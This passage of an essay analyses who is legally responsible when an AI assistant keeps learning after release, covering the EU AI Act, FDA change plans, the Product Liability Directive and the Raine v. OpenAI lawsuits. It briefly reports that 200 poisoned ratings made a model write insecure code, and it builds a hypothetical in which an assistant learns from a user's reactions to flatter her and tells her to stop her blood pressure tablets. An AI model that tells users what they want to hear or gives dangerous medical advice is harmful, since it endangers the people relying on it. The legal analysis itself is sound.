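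The AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence what it learns later. For example, a hiring tool might start with a slight preference for one university's graduates. Recruiters would then see and hire more of them, and the tool would learn from those hires that the university is a good sign. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, partly to catch problems that arise from learning, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*.

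American regulators already approve some changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell AI-enabled software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
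- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. For example, a company whose software checks photographs for skin cancer could plan to retrain it on images from new cameras and release only versions that pass a fixed test. Doctors' corrections might supply some of the training data, but the company would still be the manufacturer.

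Both the FDA's plans and the EU's exemption come close to treating whoever sets the learning rule as the maker. They also require that party to predict roughly what the rule will do. Prediction is realistic for a skin cancer detector, which has one task and a measurable error rate, but much harder for an assistant that people consult on all kinds of subjects.

### A third of the computing

Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as those in ChatGPT, since August 2025. CERRE notes that systems built on these models usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a changed version with. The Commission therefore needed another way to decide when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider.

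Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

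A user's own training would fall far short of this. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion weights, and a user retrains all of those weights on 10 million tokens of conversation:

```
threshold:        (3 × 10^25) / 3      = 10^25 operations
user's training:  6 × 10^11 × 10^7     = 6 × 10^18 operations
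```

The user's training would need less than a millionth of the threshold. The Commission expected few modifications of any kind to reach it.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed, though. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, 200 poisoned ratings were enough to make a model write insecure code in most of its answers. The threshold is only indicative, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the Commission could still decide that a modification that used little computing had changed a model significantly. The new provider would then be responsible only for the modification.

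The threshold also applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. A developer that retrains its own model remains the provider, however much the model changes. When OpenAI trains on people's thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI is modifying the model, so the ratings do not make anyone else a provider.

### As long as the manufacturer can send updates

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defect, even if they do not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

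Courts normally judge a product as it was when the manufacturer first supplied it. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product afterwards, courts also consider the period until that control ends. Being able to supply software updates is enough for control, so a company that runs an assistant on its own servers will normally keep control for as long as the service exists.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect is due to software still within its control. A company therefore could not escape liability just by proving that its assistant had learned the dangerous behaviour from users. If trolls had poisoned the ratings, their part in the damage would not reduce what the company owed the victim, although the victim's own fault could.

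A person who modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if the modification is substantial and outside the original manufacturer's control, and they then supply the product or put it into use commercially. Under this rule, a novelist who trains a private model at home is not its manufacturer, but might become one by starting a business that sells copies.

The directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, so it did not yet apply to any products in early December. The original text gave the date as 9 December, so neither the new law nor the old one would have covered products launched that day. The EU corrected the date in May.

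Older products remain under the 1985 law, but learning could bring some of them under the new law. DataGuidance explains that when continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the law treats the result as newly supplied. However, changes that the manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment generally don't count as substantial. A company that planned for its 2025 assistant to learn might therefore argue that the old law still applies, even if the assistant has changed a great deal.

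### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn. It makes these claims under both negligence and strict liability, of which only negligence requires carelessness.

The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately built GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent. They object to design choices including persistent memory, which let ChatGPT accumulate personal details about their son, Adam, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their argument concerns OpenAI's decision to build the memory, so it does not matter that Adam supplied its contents.

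OpenAI's defence relies heavily on what Adam did. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that he misled ChatGPT by pretending to ask on behalf of a character, and that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

The court may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, which *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use* calls a central issue. If it is not, the strict liability claims would probably fail, though OpenAI could still be liable for negligence. If it is, the court could consider the Raines' argument, described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

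On 3 February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate the case with 11 others (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. The cases have since moved to a single court in San Francisco for pretrial work, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

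Lawyers filed four more lawsuits in October and expected them to join the group of cases, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that week, citing dangerous medical advice among other harms. The claim that memory was a design defect remained unproven.

### An assistant that learned to give dangerous advice

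Suppose a woman dislikes the side effects of her blood pressure tablets and often complains about them to her AI assistant. She thanks it when it sympathises and objects when it tells her to see a doctor. The assistant learns from these reactions, and after six months it tells her she can safely stop taking the tablets. She follows this advice and has a stroke.

A real lawsuit makes a similar allegation. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents blame her death on a schedule from ChatGPT for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

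The table covers a general-purpose assistant that a company runs on its own servers and first supplied after 8 December 2026. The first three rows apply if the woman lives in the EU and the last two if she lives in California.

| Rules | Who would answer for the advice? | What is unsettled? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably nobody, unless the company meant the assistant for a high-risk medical purpose; the duties are not yet in force | When everyday medical use gives an assistant a new purpose |
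| AI Act, general-purpose models | The company, but only for its general duties as the model's provider | Whether those duties reach a fault that affects one user |
| Product Liability Directive | The company, if the assistant was defective | Whether bad advice can make software defective, and whether the woman was partly at fault |
| FDA rules | The company, if the assistant is a medical device | When an assistant that people use for medical advice becomes a device |
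| California injury law | The company, if it was negligent or sold a defective product | Whether an assistant is a product, and whether learning from its user is a design defect |

None of these rules clearly makes the woman the assistant's maker. Under the AI Act, an assistant's intended purpose is the one its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so her conversations would not change it. But CERRE warns that the rule fits poorly when an AI agent takes on a high-risk task that no one chose for it.

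The Product Liability Directive would give her the clearest route to compensation, but the company could argue that information, not a product, harmed her. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it contained a harmful health tip.

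The woman could reply that a newspaper does not adapt to its reader. Her complaint would be about software that learned to tell her what she wanted to hear, and the directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn. I think this is the better argument, but it isn't conclusive. Even if courts treated a chatbot's advice as mere information, that requirement would still matter for robots and other machines.

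She would also have to prove the defect. If the assistant stored what it learned as notes, she might find one saying that she preferred to hear that the tablets were unnecessary. If it stored what it learned in its weights, she would need the company's records. The directive allows a court to order the company to disclose them, and to presume a defect if it fails to comply. A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that one is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

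The company would probably blame her as well. Ignoring a doctor's clear warning might count as fault and reduce her compensation. Counting her thanks and complaints against her would be harsher, since she had no way to know what the assistant would learn from them.

She would have a much weaker claim if she had trained a downloaded model on her own computer. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company had sold her the model and could no longer update it, the company could argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. She could answer that a model so easily trained to endanger its owner was defective from the start. If that failed, the directive would leave her with nobody to claim against, which is close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. But if she had sold copies of her model as a business and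 a customer had followed the same advice, the customer might be able to claim against her as the model's manufacturer.
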